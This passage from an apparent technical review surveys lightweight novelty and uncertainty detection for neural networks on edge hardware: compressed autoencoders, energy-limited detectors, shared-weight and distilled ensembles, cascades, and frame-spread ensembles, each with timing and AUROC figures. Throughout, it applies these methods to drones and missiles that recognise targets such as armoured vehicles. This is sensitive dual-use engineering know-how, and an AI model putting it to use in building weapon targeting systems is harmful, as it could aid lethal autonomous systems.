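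Times on a drone could be longer or shorter than these. The reported times are averages over batches of 32 images, and KL-Matching's 0.9 milliseconds per image amounts to 28 milliseconds per batch. If much of that is fixed overhead, a drone that checks one frame at a time would take far longer than 0.9 milliseconds per frame. But the scoring code is in Python, and some of its functions cannot run on a GPU. Compiled code could be much faster. The Jetson Nano is also an old board, with 128 GPU cores compared with the Orin Nano's 1,024.

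The benchmark's use of tiny photographs also affects how its timings apply to object detectors. A detector working on full-size images takes longer per pass, so a score that adds 2 milliseconds would be a smaller share of the total, but there might be dozens of objects to score in each frame. The benchmark left out ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. It also left out autoencoders and other generative models, because their speed depends on how large a model the designer chooses.

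### What shrinking a detector does to its accuracy

Engineers can make a separate detector faster by storing its numbers at lower precision, removing layers or giving it less data. Feng and colleagues sped up their motion detector, which uses two autoencoder encoders to recognise unusual movement around a car. The original version took about half a second per result on a Raspberry Pi 3B+. They first cut its input from six consecutive motion measurements to one, then converted the encoders to 8-bit integers and moved them to a Coral Edge TPU, which plugs into the Pi's USB port.

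They put two earlier autoencoder detectors through the same conversion. One uses only an encoder, and the other also needs its decoder.

| Detector | 32-bit, Pi alone | 8-bit, Pi and Edge TPU | Memory before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, two encoders | 149.4 ms | 58.3 ms | 8.7 and 2.4 MB |
| Single images, encoder only | 230.5 ms | 20.6 ms | 14.3 and 3.7 MB |
| Single images, encoder and decoder | 346.5 ms | 492.0 ms | 101.0 and 25.5 MB |

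The motion detector's encoders became more than four times as fast, but calculating the motion still took 31.7 milliseconds on the Pi's own processor, more than half of the 58.3 milliseconds needed for each frame. At that rate the system could check 17 frames a second, provided the Pi and the accelerator did nothing else.

Most of the accuracy loss seems to have come from cutting the input from six motion measurements to one. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector raises false alarms or misses novel inputs. With the reduced input, F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.70 on driving video with artificial rain. It fell from 0.86 to 0.54 on simulated driving with unusual motion, from a dataset the detector had not trained on. The 8-bit conversion lowered accuracy only a little further, though by more than it usually does for an image classifier.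 Feng and colleagues suggest that converting the integer outputs back to decimals for the score may have lost some precision.

Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024), in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, shrank the network without changing its input. They used a Jetson Nano that controls a miniature robot car. Before compression, their first detector, which recognises unusually bright scenes, had 17 million weights and an AUROC of 0.852.

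Storing the weights as 8-bit integers cut the model from 67 to 18 megabytes, and AUROC rose slightly when the network was trained with the rounding in place. Processing an image took 56 milliseconds with fixed rounding scales and 90 when the software recalculated the scales for every image. Removing one layer cut the number of weights to 7 million, while removing a different layer cut it to 400,000 but gave a lower AUROC. Setting the smallest weights to zero had little effect on AUROC until about half the weights were gone, after which it dropped sharply.

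The final procedure, which combines these steps, made a version of the motion detector 20 percent faster on the Jetson's GPU and 28 percent faster on its CPU, with AUROC within 5 percent of the original. The GPU version used 16-bit numbers and kept most of its AUROC until only one layer remained. The 8-bit version lost accuracy much sooner as layers were removed, so a network that tolerates lower precision or fewer layers alone may not tolerate both.

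Bansal and colleagues also found that the autoencoder's training error poorly predicted how well it detected novel images. Shrinking the network often raised the error for both familiar and novel images, leaving the gap between them intact. Engineers therefore need examples of novel inputs to check each smaller version, and these tests used bright light, rain and snow. A network shrunk until it only just recognises rain as novel might no longer recognise other kinds of novel input.

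The spiking-network detector in *VMEM-φ* (Rana, Tripathi and colleagues, October 2026) shows how an average can hide this kind of loss. It uses an event camera, which reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole images. A spiking network processes these changes with units that build up a charge and fire when it passes a limit. The detector compares the statistics of these charges, which the network computes anyway, with those from normal driving. For microcontrollers, the researchers wrote a smaller version that reads only some locations in 16 of the network's 704 channels.

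They tested both versions on six kinds of artificial sensor fault. At the highest of five severities, average AUROC per frame was 0.809 for the full version and 0.769 for the small one. Averaging scores over 64 frames raised these to 0.881 and 0.831. One severity level lower, the 64-frame averages were about 0.85 and 0.70, a gap three times as wide. Most of the increase in the gap came from a fault that blanks out parts of the image. The full version detected this fault with an AUROC of 0.984, while the small version scored 0.505, about the same as chance.

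The small version used about 57 kilobytes of memory. On four microcontrollers with hardware for decimal arithmetic, the slowest of 330 runs on each took between 11 and 19 milliseconds, well within the 50 milliseconds between frames. A fifth chip, which lacked that hardware, took up to 247 milliseconds despite having a faster clock than three of the others. These times cover only the added score, not running the spiking network or collecting its charges. The 64-frame average also needs 3.2 seconds of video, during which a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel 64 metres. Rana and colleagues intended the average for gradual sensor damage, where such a delay matters less.

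### Energy measurements from a heart monitor

None of these studies measured energy. Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026) measured it for a wearable heart monitor in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*. Their comparison is unusual because it includes a normalising flow, autoencoders, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout on the same chip. The chip is a microcontroller with a 150-megahertz processor and a neural processing unit (NPU), a separate circuit for running neural networks.

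The detectors had to recognise heart recordings from patients with a disease missing from the training data. The researchers repeated the test with four different diseases left out. In a separate task, the detectors had to recognise recordings too noisy to use. None of the diffusion models the researchers tried fit in the chip's memory.

The flow's best AUROC for a single disease was 0.81, for enlarged heart muscle, and it took 0.34 seconds and less than 5 millijoules per recording on the processor. The autoencoder's best AUROC for noise was 0.99, and it took about 10 milliseconds and less than 0.1 millijoules per recording. These figures don't directly compare flows with autoencoders, because the disease recordings had 12 channels and the noise recordings had one, and the researchers chose a different network for each task. Even among autoencoders, the one chosen for enlarged heart muscle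 needed six times as much memory as the one for noise.

A fairer comparison holds every method to the same energy limit and averages its best AUROC over the four diseases. The table also includes Deep SVDD, which trains a small network to place familiar inputs near a fixed point and scores new ones by their distance from it. A dash means no version of a method met the limit for all four diseases.

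| Method | Processor, 1 mJ | Processor, 10 mJ | Processor, 100 mJ | NPU, 1 mJ | NPU, 10 mJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.689 | 0.718 | 0.721 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Autoencoder | 0.656 | 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.660 |
| Normalising flow | 0.638 | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Deep ensemble | – | 0.690 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | – | – | 0.703 | – | 0.703 |

On the processor, the autoencoder beat the flow with an energy budget of 1 millijoule, but the flow was clearly better with 10 millijoules. On the NPU, the flow's best average AUROC was only 0.673 at any energy budget, while the autoencoder's AUROC did not drop. The NPU versions all used 8-bit integers, whereas the processor could also run 32-bit versions. Every AUROC was calculated on an ordinary PC, so rounding is the most likely cause of the flow's drop.

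Results also differed widely between diseases, which the averages do not show. Monte Carlo dropout had the highest AUROC for two of the four diseases and one of the lowest for enlarged heart muscle. Extra passes did not always improve the result. For enlarged heart muscle, a detector that reconstructs the recording 512 times matched the flow's AUROC of 0.81 but used about 179 times the energy.

Ibrahim and colleagues then put the Deep SVDD detector in front of the network that diagnoses the disease, so that rejected recordings never reach it. If the detector uses energy E_f, the diagnostic network uses E_c and the detector rejects a fraction r of recordings, the average energy is

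E = E_f + (1 − r)·E_c

With a small diagnostic network, this arrangement used 1.9 to 7.0 millijoules per recording, compared with 8.8 to 17.5 millijoules for ensembles and 52.5 for 30 dropout passes. It raised the share of correct decisions by 15 to 19 percentage points over accepting every recording. A single pass of the diagnostic network uses about 1.8 millijoules, so the check used more energy than it saved. The researchers chose each method's rejection threshold after seeing the test results, which biases all the accuracy figures upward.

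A drone would probably not get the same savings, because it usually has to keep tracking objects in an unusual frame and so could seldom skip its object detector.

Each heart recording also contains only about 6,000 numbers, and the monitor has ten seconds to process it. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 200 times as many numbers, and a camera may deliver 30 such images a second. The researchers limited the separate detectors to 512,000 weights, and a flow of that size might be far too small for these images.

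The researchers estimated the energy for dropout and ensembles by measuring one pass and multiplying by the number of passes. All the energy figures exclude the final score calculation and the energy the chip would use while idle. Two of the four researchers work for NXP, which makes the chip. Even so, the ranking under a fixed energy limit is useful evidence that a small separate detector can compete with repeated passes, at least when inputs are small.

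### Operations that accelerators cannot run

An accelerator helps only if it supports the operations a detector needs. When Feng and colleagues tested the decoder-based detector, most of the decoder's layers could not run on the Edge TPU, so the intermediate results had to travel back to the Raspberry Pi over USB. The transfer took more time than the accelerator had saved, and the 8-bit version was 42 percent slower than the original. Before that, the researchers had to remove some layers that shrink and re-enlarge the image to convert the model, which made the network bigger.

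On the heart monitor's chip, the last part of the classifier used for Monte Carlo dropout had to stay on the general-purpose processor because the study's own tool for splitting up the network did not support some common steps, such as averaging each feature map and joining lists of numbers. The NPU still cut the energy for one set of 30 passes from 52.5 to 3.9 millijoules, because it ran the most demanding layers. Unsupported steps matter less when they come at the end of a network and involve little data.

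Monte Carlo dropout also needs new random masks for each pass, which an accelerator may be unable to generate. Ibrahim and colleagues multiplied the figures for one pass and calculated accuracy on a PC, so their results do not show that the NPU can switch units off at random. If an accelerator cannot generate random numbers, the main processor could generate the masks and send them as extra inputs for the accelerator to multiply, but it would have to send new data on every pass. If dropout is used only before the last layer, the accelerator could compute the features once and the main processor could repeat the last layer with different masks.

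Most distance-based scores need only the features, and both chips can supply these. Ibrahim and colleagues had the network output its features and left the distance calculation to other software. Feng and colleagues likewise read the encoders' outputs from the Edge TPU and calculated the score on the Pi. At 8 bits each, 512 features take up half a kilobyte, which is trivial to send even over USB.

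ODIN is a much worse fit because of its backward pass, while GradNorm's last-layer formula could run on the main processor.

These results cover only two chips and the software the researchers used with them. To find out whether the Hailo-8L, another chip on DARPA's list, can run a particular network, a designer would have to convert that network and check which layers the chip supports.

### Sharing the computer with other programs

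Bench tests usually run one program alone on the computer. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) measured how MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, performed on an Orin Nano while other programs competed for the computer's resources. The test ran the classifier once on the GPU and once on the general-purpose processor.

| Other work on the board | GPU, average | Processor, average | Processor, slowest 1% take at least |
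|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 ms | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| Processor 25% busy | 10.6 ms | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| Processor 75% busy | 10.6 ms | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| Processor 75% busy, plus memory, disk and radio activity | 10.6 ms | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

The GPU version stayed below 11 milliseconds under every load in the table, while the processor version took seven times its normal average time under the heaviest load. Even with the processor 25 percent busy, one pass in a hundred took at least 111 milliseconds, more than three times the average. A drone that analyses 30 frames a second makes 36,000 passes in a twenty-minute flight, so at that rate 360 frames would take at least that long. The answers barely changed under any of these loads, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the delays.

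This matters for single-pass detectors because designers may want to calculate the score on the general-purpose processor while the GPU starts on the next frame. Several detectors in Luan and colleagues' benchmark had to run on that processor anyway. A novelty score takes much less computation than a MobileNetV2 pass, so the delay would probably be shorter, but the score would still have to wait while the flight software runs. Swami's two versions also used different software and numerical precision, so the GPU may not account for the whole difference.

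Unusually slow passes can corrupt the timing measurements. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) describes timing an Orin Nano with an external instrument that read an electrical signal from the board. A long pulse marked the start of each test, and a shorter one marked each pass. Passes on the general-purpose processor took about 80 to 250 milliseconds, and the analysis software mistook some of the slow ones for the start marker. The summary statistics still looked normal. Each test also had only 100 passes, too few to learn much about events that happen once in a thousand.

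Competing work can also slow a network running on a GPU. Swami found no slowdown with up to four other networks on the GPU, but MobileNetV2 ran only ten times a second and left the GPU mostly free. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) also found no interference between copies of ResNet-18 on an AGX Orin, because the network was too small to use all of the GPU.

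A larger network, ResNet-50, behaved differently in *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025). One timed step took 1 to 2 milliseconds on an Orin Nano with one or two copies running, about 30 times as long with four, and 70 times as long with eight. The board sets aside three processor cores for heavy work, so a fourth copy may have had to wait for a core as well as for the GPU. Running more copies reduced the total images processed per second, while using larger batches increased it. An ensemble on this board would therefore probably run better as one program that batches its networks than as five separate programs.

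Wickramasuriya, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation*, measured a heavier workload on a research drone with an Orin NX. Their network estimates the drone's position relative to a ship. They ran up to four copies of it at once, each on a different image, with and without the flight controller on the same board.

| Copies of the network | Results per second, alone | Delay, alone | Results per second, with flight controller | Delay, with flight controller |
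|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.18 s | 4.7 | 0.21 s |
| 2 | 9.0 | 0.22 s | 8.7 | 0.23 s |
| 3 | 9.8 | 0.30 s | 9.0 | 0.33 s |
| 4 | 11.1 | 0.36 s | 10.0 | 0.40 s |

With one copy, adding the flight controller reduced the rate by 15 percent. Four copies roughly doubled the number of results per second, but each result took nearly twice as long to arrive.

The same figures suggest that running an ensemble's networks at the same time might roughly halve its processing time. Four passes one after another would take 0.84 seconds with the flight controller running, while four at once took 0.40. If the five LAF-YOLOv10 networks in the earlier example overlapped equally well, they would take about 100 milliseconds per frame instead of 206, which is still far too slow for a camera at 30 frames per second. The four copies also nearly filled the GPU's memory and used almost all its computing capacity,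 which would leave little for anything else.

Speed also changed over time, in one case falling from 8.7 to 8.55 results per second over two hours. Wickramasuriya and colleagues therefore set the system to run slightly below its top speed to keep the rate steady. They also note that the board is sensitive to ambient temperature.

A platform can respond to a heavy load by switching to a smaller network. *RAMS* (Khemani, Leri and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this with three sizes of YOLOv8, all kept in memory so that switching is immediate. On a laptop processor, the medium version took 448 milliseconds when the computer was otherwise idle and more than 1,500 during bursts of other work. But in road scenes the medium version found 59 percent of pedestrians and cyclists, while the smallest, working on smaller images, found only 24 percent.

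Switching between network sizes creates two further problems for novelty detection. If the smaller network used when the computer is busiest draws fewer boxes, a box-based score covers fewer objects. Each network also produces different features, so the platform would need separate stored statistics and a separate threshold for each size.

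## Ways to keep part of an ensemble's benefit

Several designs use fewer computing resources than a full ensemble. Some share weights or layers between members, which mainly saves memory or arithmetic. Others run fewer members on each image, which saves time but can delay the warning or leave some images checked by only one member.

### Sharing weights between members

BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba proposed in 2020, stores one full set of weights W. For every layer, each member m also has two short lists of scaling factors, r for the layer's inputs and s for its outputs:

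weight from input i to output j in member m = Wᵢⱼ × rₘᵢ × sₘⱼ

If the shared weight is 2, a member with factors of 1.5 and 1 has an effective weight of 3, and a member with factors of 0.5 and 1.2 has an effective weight of 1.2. The computer multiplies the inputs by r, applies W and multiplies the results by s, without having to build these effective weights. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights but only 1,024 factors per member, so five members add 2 percent to its storage. Storing five full copies of the layer instead would add 400 percent.

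Tiny Deep Ensemble, by Ahmed and colleagues, duplicates only the normalisation layers, which rescale each feature z to keep its values in a convenient range:

y = γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose z is 3, μ is 1 and σ is 2, so the fraction is 1. A member with a γ of 1 and a β of 0 outputs 1. A member with a γ of 0.5 and a β of −0.7 outputs −0.2, which the next ReLU unit turns into 0. The first member therefore uses the feature and the second drops it, even though both have the same main weights.

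Engineers can also start from a network they already have, freeze its weights, then reset and retrain the normalisation layers for each new member. In the image classifier that Ahmed and colleagues examined, parameters other than the main weights and biases made up about 1 percent of the total. If the same share held for LAF-YOLOv10, Scaleout's ground stations could send a five-member update of about 5 megabytes instead of 23.

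Ahmed and colleagues say their method needs only one pass on hardware that processes batches. The software makes five copies of the image, sends them through the network together and applies a different member's normalisation to each copy. The shared layers still process five images. For LAF-YOLOv10, that takes about 45 billion operations instead of 9 billion, although the computer loads the weights only once. Their estimate that the ensemble takes no longer than a single network therefore assumes that the hardware has enough idle capacity for the extra work. They give latency and memory relative to one network and do not name a device on which they timed it. On a chip that cannot process batches, the five members run in sequence and take about five times as long.

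This saves little of what a drone detector on a Jetson is short of. Five copies of LAF-YOLOv10's weights already fit easily in memory, and sharing them does not reduce the large intermediate results that slow the detector down. Software that prepares networks for such boards also often merges each normalisation layer into the layer before it. Engineers would have to turn that off, because merging would create a separate set of weights for each member.

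Members that share most of their weights may also make similar mistakes. In ten tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the accuracy of five-member ensembles on familiar images stayed within 0.7 percentage points of a single network's, falling slightly in six tests and rising slightly in four. Ordinary ensembles usually improve accuracy by more than that.

The entropy of the method's predictions rose more from familiar to novel images than it did with an ordinary ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout or BatchEnsemble. This is weaker evidence than an AUROC, because average entropy can double while many novel images still score lower than familiar ones. Nine of the ten classes in one test collection also appear in the training set, so most of its images show familiar kinds of object.

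### Several outputs on one network

An early exit is a small classifier attached partway through a network, originally to save time by letting the network stop early on easy images. Averaging several exits' answers also gives a kind of ensemble in a single pass, but the early exits are less accurate because they have less information. Ghanathe and Wilton (2024), in *QUTE*, attached two exits to a small image classifier and found they were right 60 and 71 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the final output. An earlier design compensated by adding layers to each exit, which added 397,000 weights.

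QUTE needs only 8,200. It places several lightweight output blocks, or heads, at the end of the network and uses early exits only during training. Before each batch of training images, the software copies part of each exit's weights into a matching head. This pushes the heads towards different predictions, because each exit learned from a different depth of the network. After training, engineers remove the exits and the original output, and the device averages the heads' predictions.

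Ghanathe and Wilton measured size and time on two microcontrollers. The larger runs at 216 megahertz and typically draws 285 milliwatts, while the smaller runs at 80 megahertz and draws 25 milliwatts. The table gives results for small photographs on the larger chip and spoken words on the smaller one. The ordinary ensemble has only two members.

| Design | Photographs, larger chip | Spoken words, smaller chip |
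|---|---|---|
| One network | 344 KB, 58 ms | 85 KB, 161 ms |
| Ensemble of two | 423 KB, 116 ms | 111 KB, 321 ms |
| Early exits with added layers | 736 KB, 65 ms | 158 KB, 376 ms |
| QUTE | 355 KB, 60 ms | 93 KB, 173 ms |

QUTE added 3 percent to the processing time for photographs and 8 percent for spoken words, while an ensemble of two networks doubled both times. At the larger chip's typical power, processing a photograph would use about 17 millijoules with QUTE and 33 with the ensemble. The ensemble increased the program's size by much less than its running time, because the two networks share some code. In the photograph test, QUTE fitted in the smaller chip's memory, but the ensemble exceeded it by 1.9 kilobytes.

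In a test of how well each method separated correctly classified photographs from pictures of house numbers, AUROC was 0.88 for the single network, 0.91 for QUTE and 0.92 for the ensemble. Leaving out misclassified photographs makes this task easier than ordinary novelty detection. When the networks were trained on handwritten digits and the novel images were pictures of clothing, the single network's AUROC was only 0.07 because it was nearly always more confident about the clothing than about the digits. QUTE scored 0.84 and the ensemble 0.78.

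QUTE's heads all read the same final feature maps, so, like last-layer dropout and the single-pass scores, it cannot separate objects that produce the same features. Members of a full ensemble can learn different features. A larger classifier with 200 classes also needed bigger heads to approach the best methods, and raising the number of heads from eight to ten made its probabilities slightly worse. Ghanathe and Wilton tested only classifiers, not object detectors, which are larger still.

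### Distilling an ensemble into one network

In distillation, engineers train the full ensemble and then train a single network, called the student, to reproduce the ensemble's outputs. The platform runs only the student, so the ensemble's computation happens only during training.

A student that copies only the ensemble's average doesn't learn how much the members disagree. In the earlier two-network example, it would learn the same answer for the blurred vehicle and the armoured vehicle, because the two networks' average was the same for both.

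Hydra, a 2020 design, keeps the disagreement between ensemble members by giving the student a separate head to copy each one. Ghanathe and Wilton tested it with heads as small as QUTE's. It separated photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.90, between the scores of the single network and the full ensemble. But its F1 score on familiar photographs was 0.82, below the single network's 0.83. The original Hydra uses larger heads, so the test shows what Hydra can do within a microcontroller's limits but is weaker evidence of how it would perform on a Jetson.

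Choosing the student's training images is also difficult. Members of an ensemble mostly agree on familiar images, so a student trained only on those gets few examples of disagreement. Engineers could add unlabelled images of other things, but the student might still fail to reproduce the ensemble's outputs for a vehicle unlike anything in its training images.

### Random sampling without ordinary repeated passes

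Qendro and colleagues use a single pass to approximate the spread of answers that Monte Carlo dropout gets from many. Each layer receives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every input, and works out the mean and variance of each output:

mean = Σ w·p·μ + b

variance = Σ w²·[p(μ² + σ²) − p²μ²]

Here w is a weight, b is a constant and p is the probability that a unit stays on. If one input is exactly 2, its weight is 3, b is 0 and p is 0.5, the output is either 6 or 0 with equal probability. The formulas give the correct mean of 3 and variance of 9 (a standard deviation of 3) without any random draws. At the end, the software draws random sets of logits from the calculated distribution and applies softmax to each set, which takes very little time.

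Computing the variance takes a separate set of multiplications in each layer, so the arithmetic is closer to two passes than one, but still far less than 30 passes. Qendro and colleagues report that the method cut running time and energy by a factor of 8 to 28 compared with the alternatives, in tests of a five-layer network on Jetson TX2 and Nano boards with motion-sensor and speech data. The approximation may become less accurate over many layers because it treats the inputs to each layer as independent, with bell-shaped distributions. It also requires a network trained with dropout, which many object detectors don't use.

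Another approach is to build the randomness into the chip. Ahmed and colleagues describe a series of designs that turn off units at random using spintronic devices, which are magnetic components that can switch randomly. These designs also store each weight as a single bit, which takes 1/32 of the memory of a 32-bit weight, and do their calculations inside the memory. Later versions use fewer of the circuits that generate the random choices, because each one takes up chip area and adds delay.

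Generating random numbers faster does not remove the need for repeated passes. If generating them took 10 percent of the time for each pass, eliminating that step would make 30 passes take as long as 27 do now. The larger gains come from one-bit weights and computing in memory, which would also speed up a network without dropout. To get these gains, a designer would have to adopt an experimental chip, because the Jetson modules found in drones and missiles have no such circuits.

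Ordinary microcontrollers also lack specialised sampling hardware. Ghanathe and Wilton excluded dropout from their timings for this reason, as did Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) in *TCUQ*. Dropout is still possible on such chips because a general-purpose processor can generate the random choices in software, but the processor would still have to make all the passes through the network.

### Running a second network only when needed

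A cascade runs one member first and runs the next only if the result is doubtful. Earlier cascades passed on every image about which the first network was uncertain, which works well for improving classification but wastes computation on images so uncertain that the system would reject them anyway. Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, pass on only the images whose scores fall in a window around the rejection threshold.

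Suppose a drone flags any object with an energy above −5, but runs a second network and averages the two energies when the first is between −6 and −4. The drone accepts an object that scores −9 and flags one that scores −1 without running the second network. If an object scores −5.5 on the first network and −3.5 on the second, the average is −4.5, so the drone flags an object that the first network alone would have accepted.

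With a window that sent 20 percent of familiar images to the second network, the cascade averaged 1.2 passes per image. Xia and Bouganis timed it on a server, using only familiar images. The task was to accept as many answers as possible while keeping errors among the accepted answers to 5 percent.

| Design | Answers accepted | Time per image, server processor | Images per second, server GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
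| One network | 54.2% | 39.7 ms | 826 |
| Ensemble of two | 57.5% | 84.2 ms | 439 |
| Cascade of two | 57.0% | 50.6 ms | 687 |
| Packed ensemble | 53.7% | 67.6 ms | 335 |

The cascade kept 85 percent of the ensemble's gain and took 27 percent more time than a single network. The packed ensemble, which divides one network into several narrow ones that run side by side, was slower than the cascade and accepted slightly fewer answers than the single network. For novelty detection, Xia and Bouganis reported only operation counts, not timings. They also showed that the window works with early exits inside one network, which would avoid storing a second network.

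The cascade has a serious weakness for novelty detection because it does not check the first network's confident errors. If that network classifies an armoured vehicle as a truck with high confidence, the score lies far outside the window and the second network never processes the image. In a full ensemble, the other members would also process the image and might classify it differently.

### A second network or a larger one

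A designer with spare computing time could also use it for a single larger network. Xia and Bouganis compared this option with an ensemble at equal computation. They took two families of efficient image classifiers, trained five sizes of each on ImageNet, and made an ensemble of two networks at each size.

An ensemble of two small networks did slightly worse than one larger network with the same number of operations at deciding which answers to accept on familiar images, but at larger sizes the ensemble did better. Cascades beat single networks at all sizes. In one case, a cascade of two medium-sized networks accepted about as many answers as a single network two sizes larger, with less than 30 percent of the operations.

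The case for adding a second network rather than enlarging the first is stronger for novelty detection. Xia and Bouganis used the energy score and two sets of novel photographs, one covering many kinds of object and the other mainly plants. Adding a second network consistently reduced the share of novel images accepted, compared with using either network alone. Enlarging a single network did not reliably reduce that share, and for one family of networks it sometimes worsened results on the plant photographs.

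This comparison does not settle the choice for a drone, because it covers only classifiers and ensembles of two. A larger object detector may find vehicles that a smaller one misses. Equal operations also do not guarantee equal running time on a board limited by memory traffic.

### When the cost depends on the image

A cascade can meet a deadline on average but miss it on some frames. YOLOv5n took 24.1 milliseconds on the Orin Nano. If a cascade of two such networks needed the second one for 20 percent of frames, it would average 28.9 milliseconds, less than the 33.3 milliseconds between frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera. But every frame that needed both networks would take 48.2 milliseconds.

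These slow frames would probably come in groups. An unfamiliar vehicle that falls in the window in one frame is likely to do so in the next, because consecutive images are almost the same. The drone would then analyse about 21 frames a second for as long as the vehicle stayed in view, and its position estimates would be less current just when it had to decide what to do. An opponent might be able to slow the drone with decoys that look ambiguous.

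Xia and Bouganis saw a related slowdown when half of their test images were novel. They suggest that more novel than familiar images fell in the window, particularly when the threshold was set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones. To correct this, they collect scores during use and move the window so that it again contains about 20 percent of all images. This made the cascade at least as efficient as a single larger network in every novelty test. However, the adjustment controls only the average computation per image, and any one image can still need both networks. In a region full of unfamiliar objects, it also keeps that average down by not running the second network on some of them.

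Engineers who must guarantee a response time have to plan for the slowest path through the cascade. If both networks can finish before the deadline, the cascade still saves energy, but the time it frees on easy frames is available only for work that can wait. If they cannot, the software can stop at the deadline and use the first network's answer, which leaves the most doubtful objects without the second check, or it can flag the object by default, which could produce many false alarms.

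QUTE and the shared-weight ensembles each do a fixed amount of arithmetic per image, so their maximum running time is easier to establish, although other programs can still slow them down.

### Spreading the members over successive frames

A camera usually sees the same object many times, so an ensemble can use a different member on each frame. Meding, Bodin and colleagues (2023), in *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, tested this on traffic signs. One network classifies the sign in the first frame, another in the next, and so on, and the software averages their probabilities over the T frames:

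p̄ = (1/T) Σ p_σ(t)(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the image at time t and σ(t) is the member scheduled to process it. Each frame needs one pass, however many members the ensemble has.

With five members, one run per frame, and a camera at 30 frames a second, all five have run after about 167 milliseconds. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 3.3 metres in that time. A target seen for only three frames, perhaps through a gap in the trees, is processed by only three members, each using a different view. The software would also need a separate threshold for each number of outputs from one to five, because the entropy of an average tends to rise as more members contribute to it.

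Running all five networks on one frame could take as long as running each on a different frame. For LAF-YOLOv10 on the Orin Nano, five passes in a row take 206 milliseconds either way, but using a different frame for each pass gives the drone five updates on the target's position in that time instead of one.

Meding and colleagues trained on single images and tested on about 30,000 tracks of 11 frames each, recorded at 15 frames a second. The novel signs came from a category of rare and special signs left out of training. They used half of the tracks to choose an entropy threshold, then measured how many of the rest it correctly classified as familiar or novel. They repeated this after temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen using familiar images.

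| Method | Passes per frame | Familiar signs classified correctly | Familiar and novel sorted correctly | Same, with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 97.3% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| One network with dropout | 1 | 97.1% | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| Five members, one per frame | 1 | 97.6% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Five members on every frame | 5 | 97.6% | 91.9% | 92.0% |

Spreading the members out kept essentially all of the full ensemble's benefit, but that benefit was small. A single network classified 94.9 percent of signs correctly from one frame and 97.3 percent when it averaged over the track, so most of the improvement came from seeing the sign repeatedly. The ensemble helped more with rare classes, raising accuracy from 87.7 to 89.5 percent. For novelty detection, temperature scaling gave a single network nearly the same improvement with almost no extra computation. A drone's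 designers would have fewer examples of novel objects to use in choosing a threshold.

Meding and colleagues measured the saving in computation by counting passes and did not time the method on a vehicle's computer. They expect that at least two of the five networks may have to be in working memory at once, and all five still need storage. A Jetson can easily meet these needs for small detectors, but they could rule the method out on a microcontroller.

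The method would be harder to use when an object detector has to find the targets than with traffic signs that people had already marked. If one member draws a box around an armoured vehicle and the next does not, the software may lose the track before the vote is complete. Small differences between the members' boxes could also make a target seem to jump from frame to frame, which would disturb the steering of a drone that relies on those boxes. Changes in the probabilities are also ambiguous, because they can come from a new member or a new viewing angle.

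### Consistency between frames

TCUQ, the method of Lamaakal and colleagues, uses only one network and measures how much its output changes over time. It compares the current probabilities and features with those from one, two and four frames earlier and checks whether the predicted class has changed. It also measures how confident the network is now and how far its top class is ahead of the next. A small formula combines these four signals into a score:

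U = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·s + b))

Here s holds the four signals, and w and b are constants that engineers fit beforehand on labelled examples of familiar inputs and of altered or novel ones. For images, the method keeps a history of 16 frames. With one byte per frame for each of 32 compressed features and ten classes, that history takes less than 700 bytes.

Lamaakal and colleagues timed TCUQ on the same two microcontroller models that Ghanathe and Wilton used, but the reported times for TCUQ are inconsistent. For the larger chip, Lamaakal and colleagues report in one passage that TCUQ took 31 percent less time than an ordinary ensemble on speech and 38 percent less on photographs, but in another they give a reduction of 22 percent. TCUQ plausibly runs faster than an ensemble, since it adds only a few comparisons to one pass, but how much time it saves is uncertain.

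Its accuracy is uncertain too. The reported AUROC for separating photographs from house numbers is 0.93, compared with 0.91 for QUTE. The scores for all six comparison methods match those in the QUTE paper exactly, so Lamaakal and colleagues may have reused them rather than rerun the tests under their own conditions. The test data also came from collections of separate images and short recordings, where neighbouring items show different things. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well consistency works on continuous video of one object.

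A network can also be consistently wrong. If it labels an armoured vehicle "truck" with high confidence in every frame, none of the four signals will indicate a problem. Meanwhile, a sharp turn over familiar ground could change the image enough to cause a false alarm. Members of an ensemble can disagree about a single still image, so they could flag the armoured vehicle even when a comparison between frames shows no change.

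TCUQ's threshold also moves, by default so that the highest 10 percent of recent scores exceed it, and a separate control limits how often the system may decline to answer. Even over familiar ground, 10 percent of frames would exceed the threshold, or three a second at 30 frames a second. If the drone then spent a long time over unfamiliar ground, the threshold would rise until only about 10 percent of frames exceeded it again. This keeps the number of warnings manageable, but a drone in a completely unfamiliar area would eventually give no more warnings than one that had stayed where it was trained.

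## Accuracy experiments: what lighter detectors miss

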